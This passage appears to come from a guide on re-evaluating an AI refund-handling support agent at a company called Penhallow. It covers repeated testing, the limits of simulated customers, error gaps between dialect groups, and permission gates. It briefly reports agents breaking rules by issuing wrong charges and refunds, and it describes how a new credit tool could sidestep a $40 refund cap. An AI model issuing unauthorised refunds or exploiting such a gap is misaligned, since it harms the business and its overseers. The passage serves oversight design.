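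The testers should run cases like these several times with different wording, though coded controls need fewer repeats. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and also reworded it five ways. None of the 15 models was reliably consistent from one run to the next, and many were sensitive to wording.

### What reopens the decision

If Penhallow switches to a new model, the 600 clean proposals are evidence only about the old agent. The new model may well be better, but it still needs to be checked. Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability had improved only slightly over two years, even as models became more capable. Recent models broke fewer rules in their simulated airline support, but wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation.

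Penhallow could first run the old cases through the new model. This takes little effort and can identify a model that is clearly worse, but recorded customers can't answer new questions. Simulated customers can, though they are unreliable stand-ins for real ones. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the same support agent and changed only the model playing the customer, and the agent's success rate ranged from 67% to 76%. Compared with real people in the US, simulated customers made the agent look better on moderately difficult tasks and worse on the hardest ones.

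Fresh evidence is easier to get after release than during the pilot, because at 20,000 refunds a month Penhallow receives 600 requests in about a day. It could hold all refunds while two people check a random sample of 600 spread over two weeks, but honest customers would wait longer. It might do better to give the new model only a small share of requests and hold only those refunds.

A new tool reopens the decision because it can create a way around an old limit. Suppose Penhallow lets the agent issue account credits. The $40 cap covers only refunds, so a customer could get a $40 refund and then a $40 credit for the same complaint. Credits should start on hold, and the gate should count refunds and credits toward one total.

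A new group of customers can change both the cost of a mistake and the error rate. If Penhallow extends the agent to annual plans, a refund could be $480 instead of $40, and 100 wrong ones would cost $48,000. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, an agent using the older model GPT-4o completed 50.6% of retail support tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, task difficulty and experience with AI. Differences between young participants in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria weren't statistically significant. A current model may have a smaller gap, but to find out, Penhallow would have to count errors separately for each new group.

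Penhallow doesn't need to reopen every action after every change. If somebody corrects one template, a person can check that template without rechecking refunds. The blocks on deletion and role changes depend on the permissions of the agent's login, not on the model. Penhallow should test them again whenever somebody changes that login, the account system or the tools the agent can reach.
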